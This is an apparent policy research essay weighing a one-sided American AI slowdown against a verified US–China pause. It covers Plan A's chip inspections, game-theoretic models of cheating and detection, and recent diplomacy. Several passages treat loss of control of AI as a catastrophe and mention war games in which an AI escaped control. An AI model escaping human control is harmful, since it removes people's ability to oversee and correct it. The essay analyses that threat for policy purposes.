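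People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to dislike delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, and faster progress would save some of them. But if a year's slowdown reduced extinction risk by even one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation, so it would be worthwhile for people alive today as well.

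A long delay could expose humanity to other dangers. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander guessed that without AI, humanity had more than a 50% chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century, mostly because of engineered diseases or failing institutions. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Spread evenly over a century, a 50% risk is about 0.7% a year. These other dangers are a good argument against giving up AI for generations but a weak one against a one-year slowdown.

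### If loss of control is equally likely whoever leads

Suppose the risk of losing control of AI is 20% if China leads or if the West leads without slowing, and 12% if the West slows and keeps its lead. If loss of control were the only possible catastrophe, slowing would reduce the overall risk unless the West were certain to lose its lead. The objection to slowing would then depend entirely on what China might do with AI that it did control.

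The same sum can include lasting authoritarian rule. A one in eight chance of such rule in the 80% of cases where China led and kept control of its AI would add 10 percentage points to c.

| How lasting authoritarian rule enters | w | w′ | c | Slowing helps if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20% | 12% | 20% | 100% |
| One in eight under China, none under the West | 20% | 12% | 30% | 44% |
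| The same, but counted as half as bad as losing control | 20% | 12% | 25% | 62% |
| One in eight under China, one in twenty under the West | 24% | 16.4% | 30% | 56% |

The last row includes the chance that an American monopoly on superintelligence also ends in dictatorship. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. They show that someone who rejects the claim that Chinese labs are more reckless can still have a reason to protect the lead, though a weaker one if American power is dangerous too.

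The effect of a slowdown also depends on why the risk of losing control would be equal for Chinese and American labs. Chinese labs might be about as careful as American labs in a hurry. The three leading American labs seem more careful at present, but their precautions are inadequate too. Shulman also points out that either government, if it believed the danger was real, could stop its own companies from building AI that might overthrow it. If care still makes a difference, slowing down reduces the risk by giving Western labs more time.

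The risk might instead be equal because nobody can align very capable AI. *What if we just didn't build AGI* argues that, while alignment remains unsolved, any AGI could be a catastrophe whoever builds it first. Neither being first nor having a few extra months would then help much. If the risk of losing control were 60% for an unslowed West, a slowed West and China, the numerator of the break-even fraction would be zero, and a one-sided slowdown would only postpone the danger.

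If alignment takes years of work, a pause has to last for years, and the United States can't pause that long alone without falling behind. In Gan's simulations, a pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. The 24-month risk rises to 79% if the danger continues after the first country finishes, because China still has to finish with weaker safety research.

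## Can a slowdown be made to depend on China's doing the same?

The United States can make a slowdown conditional on China's, but only if each country can catch the other cheating before the cheater benefits. Catching cheating in time gets harder the longer a pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips. Neither government has offered to slow down.

Many people who want a long pause want a mutual one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while people kept using today's safe applications. Such a deal avoids the usual objection to a one-sided slowdown, but it achieves nothing until both governments sign, whereas other designs could start sooner.

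### Three ways to attach a condition

| Design | When American labs slow down | What happens if China doesn't | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first, then invite China | At once | Washington decides whether to carry on | China benefits without giving anything up |
| Keep a margin | While the lead is above, say, four months | American labs speed up again | Nobody can measure the lead precisely |
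| Verified agreement | Once both sides have signed and can inspect | No slowdown | It may come too late |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now leans towards having the United States slow down before China does. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests requiring American companies to spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and training. They now spend perhaps half on research. If China then raced ahead recklessly, Washington would press it for a deal. Kokotajlo guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The square-root rule gives 37%, which would cut an 8-month lead to about 5 months in a year, by the equations used earlier.

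If American labs aim only to keep a set margin over Chinese labs, they can automatically reward Chinese restraint by slowing down too. Anthropic has made a similar commitment as a company, promising to delay only while it has "a significant lead." But Kimi K3's index score alone was consistent with a lag of 3.8 to 7.3 months, so a four-month margin could disappear before anyone noticed. Chinese labs could also keep their best models secret to make the American lead look safer than it was.

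An agreement could also require different concessions from each country. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When being ahead is worth a lot, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is within a certain range.

### Plan A

The most detailed design for a verified agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 better known as Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its central demand, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. It would work roughly like this:

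1. In 2029 the two governments declare where their AI chips are and stop new training runs while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make, and use sales records to trace the old ones.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
4. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies publish their training methods but not their models' weights.
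5. In 2035 everyone pauses at the level of top human experts. Researchers spend five years on alignment, with help from those AIs, before development restarts in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The group thinks inspections could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology is one or two years away. The remaining 1.5% could go into a secret project. In the group's example, the Chinese Communist Party hides one under a hydroelectric power station, and the group estimated that it would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The square-root rule gives a similar answer, since research with 1.5% of the chips runs at about 12% of full speed and an 18-month takeoff would therefore take about 12 years.

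That estimate assumes that AI research will keep needing a lot of chips. A commenter on the group's announcement worried that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting what researchers can tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both points seem right. Alexander accepts that such a deal has to achieve its purpose before ordinary laboratories can train dangerous models.

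The bigger problem is that if the deal collapses, the race that follows could be much faster. Chips would keep accumulating under Plan A, so a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033, by Kokotajlo's rough estimate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this adds little danger if an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. If the ordinary risk is more like 10%, the extra chips could make the danger much greater.

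Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the other's new chips. The chips could be designed to stop working without a regular code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without bombing either country's homeland. Using this power would invite retaliation in kind, and the economic damage would grow as both countries came to depend on AI. By the late 2030s, a government might well tolerate some cheating to avoid that damage.

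### What stops a country from cheating

Gan, whose model produced the catch-up times above, also analyses a pause as a game between two countries. These are the payoffs before either country pays for inspections:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5 each | United States 0.6, China 3.2 |
| United States advances | United States 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

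Each number is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what the country would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances alone. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So

mutual pause = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

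successful secret advance = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Gan chose these values for illustration. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without inspections each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. So they race and get 1.0 each.

Inspections change this because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own research, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

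2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which means p has to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. The threat to restart is believable because racing (1.0) is better than waiting while the rival advances (0.6).

A one-in-three chance of detection deters only a government that makes this calculation. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would be willing to pay for in this example. The price of monitoring also leaves out the loss of secrecy. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

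### Why the agreement weakens with time

Detecting cheating "in time" means detecting it before China catches up with the paused American frontier. The longer a pause lasts, the less time China would need to catch up, even if everyone complies, because a secret programme that starts later has more chips. Inspectors then have to find cheating faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time after a secret advance | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for inspections |
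|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Each country can get 1.0 by refusing the agreement and racing. Cooperation stops being worth its cost when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. The visible American lead hasn't changed at all by then. Gan also reports how other assumptions move that date:

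| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| China matches American safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
| The United States needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

Cheaper inspections help most in keeping both countries to a pause. Safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. Slower growth in compute would help too.

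The 18.9 months depends on the same low figure for China's own research as the 12-month catch-up time, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. If that research ran at 42% of the American pace, cooperation would fail after 2.5 months. At Parrack's 53%, the catch-up time would start at about 7 months and cooperation would fail almost immediately, though halving the cost of inspections would keep it going for a little over a year.

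How long the agreement lasts also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. At the 80% risk used in Gan's main simulation, the United States would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not believable at first. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. At a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement barely lasts beyond the first day.

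Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of these periods. But in Gan's model a cheating country runs its normal research programme in secret, whereas under Plan A it would have only the chips inspectors had failed to find. Destroying the new chips after a breakdown would also undo much of the growth that weakens the agreement. However, Plan A is designed to let other countries catch up, and when countries are equal, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. In Gan's version with two equal countries, cooperation can hold for 12.4 months if winning takes a 12-month lead, but cannot hold at all if a 6-month lead is enough. Plan A therefore depends heavily on finding nearly all the chips and being able to destroy the new ones.

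### When self-interest is enough

A country might also pause without inspections if it was frightened enough of its own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how frightened it would have to be. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In their model, each country either races, with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A country that pauses is slower but can still win. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both countries C. If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when

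C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both behave the same way, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. The follower faces a higher q, so it needs a stronger fear of losing control. Suppose the United States would win 80% of the time and σ is 0.2. The formulas then give these thresholds:

| | Winner takes everything (W = 1) | Losing is half as good as winning (W = 0.5) |
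|---|---|---|
| United States pauses if China pauses | Always | Always |
| United States pauses even if China races | C at least 0.27 | Always |
| China pauses if the United States pauses | C at least 1.8 | C at least 0.41 |
| China pauses even if the United States races | C at least 4.1 | C at least 1.5 |

If the winner takes everything, a moratorium suits both countries only if losing control is at least 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. If that ratio, C, is between 0.27 and 1.8, the United States pauses and China races, as critics of a one-sided slowdown expect. If coming second is tolerable, a moratorium suits both countries at a much lower C. A lead of a few months probably isn't decisive, so the second column may be closer to the truth, but Chinese leaders would have to believe that too.

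Gan's game gives a similar result if advancing alone is more dangerous than Gan assumes. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from a successful secret advance at 20%. If the risk were above 34%, the advance would be worth less than a mutual pause, and deterring it would not require inspectors.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which makes a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence is mainly open letters, surveys of Americans and the new AI safety institutes, so little can be inferred from it about Beijing. The recent warnings in Chinese official documents are better evidence for their argument, though Trump's claim that the dangers "won't happen" is evidence against it. They also model the race as a single decision by two countries, and the race ends when one of them wins.

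### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing their agreed dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which falls far short of a limit on development. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

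*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is," while Xi repeated that AI should stay under human control. Chinese officials had dismissed the American calls for a slowdown that month, so neither government was asking for one.

The practical work has been slow. In mid-November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country should have a way to warn the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Five days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the governments also plan to share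 good practice in testing advanced models. This could prove more useful than the channel, because two countries can't share a ceiling on capability until they agree on how to measure it.

Wider efforts have the same gap. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world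 to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

Official positions could change quickly after a serious accident. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them Washington and Beijing agreed to a drastic joint shutdown, though usually too late, after an AI had escaped control. This is a good reason to develop inspection technology now, even while neither government wants an agreement.

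### Would going first bring China in?

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders might want a deal if they come to fear losing control of AI, or if they realise that they won't catch up and prefer an enforced tie. Kokotajlo thinks they probably hold neither view at present and expect their position to improve with time.

A one-sided American slowdown would strengthen the first of these reasons and weaken the second. It would make the warnings more convincing, because giving up part of a valuable lead is better evidence of fear than a speech, but it would also make catching up look easier. A mild slowdown that left American labs five months ahead would probably barely weaken the second reason. A complete halt would remove it within about a year, because China would at least catch up without signing an agreement.

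Under Gan's payoffs, if the United States promised to pause whatever happened, China would get 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by joining the pause. If American labs were sure to restart as soon as China advanced, China would get only 1.0 by advancing, and joining would be clearly better. A slowdown is therefore more likely to bring China in if it has an end date, or a published condition for speeding up again, than if it is open-ended.

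Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue safety both alone and with others. They argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to. If they are right, some American restraint could help simply by not giving Beijing a reason to start. Kokotajlo adds that China would gain less from staying out of a slowdown than it seems, because an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs too.

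Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made a deal less likely, partly because smuggling means that even Beijing may not know where all of China's chips are, and so may be unable to prove that it is complying. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections, since chips are what Chinese labs most lack. But more chips would speed up China's research and leave less time to catch cheating, unless they went straight into data centres that American inspectors could audit.
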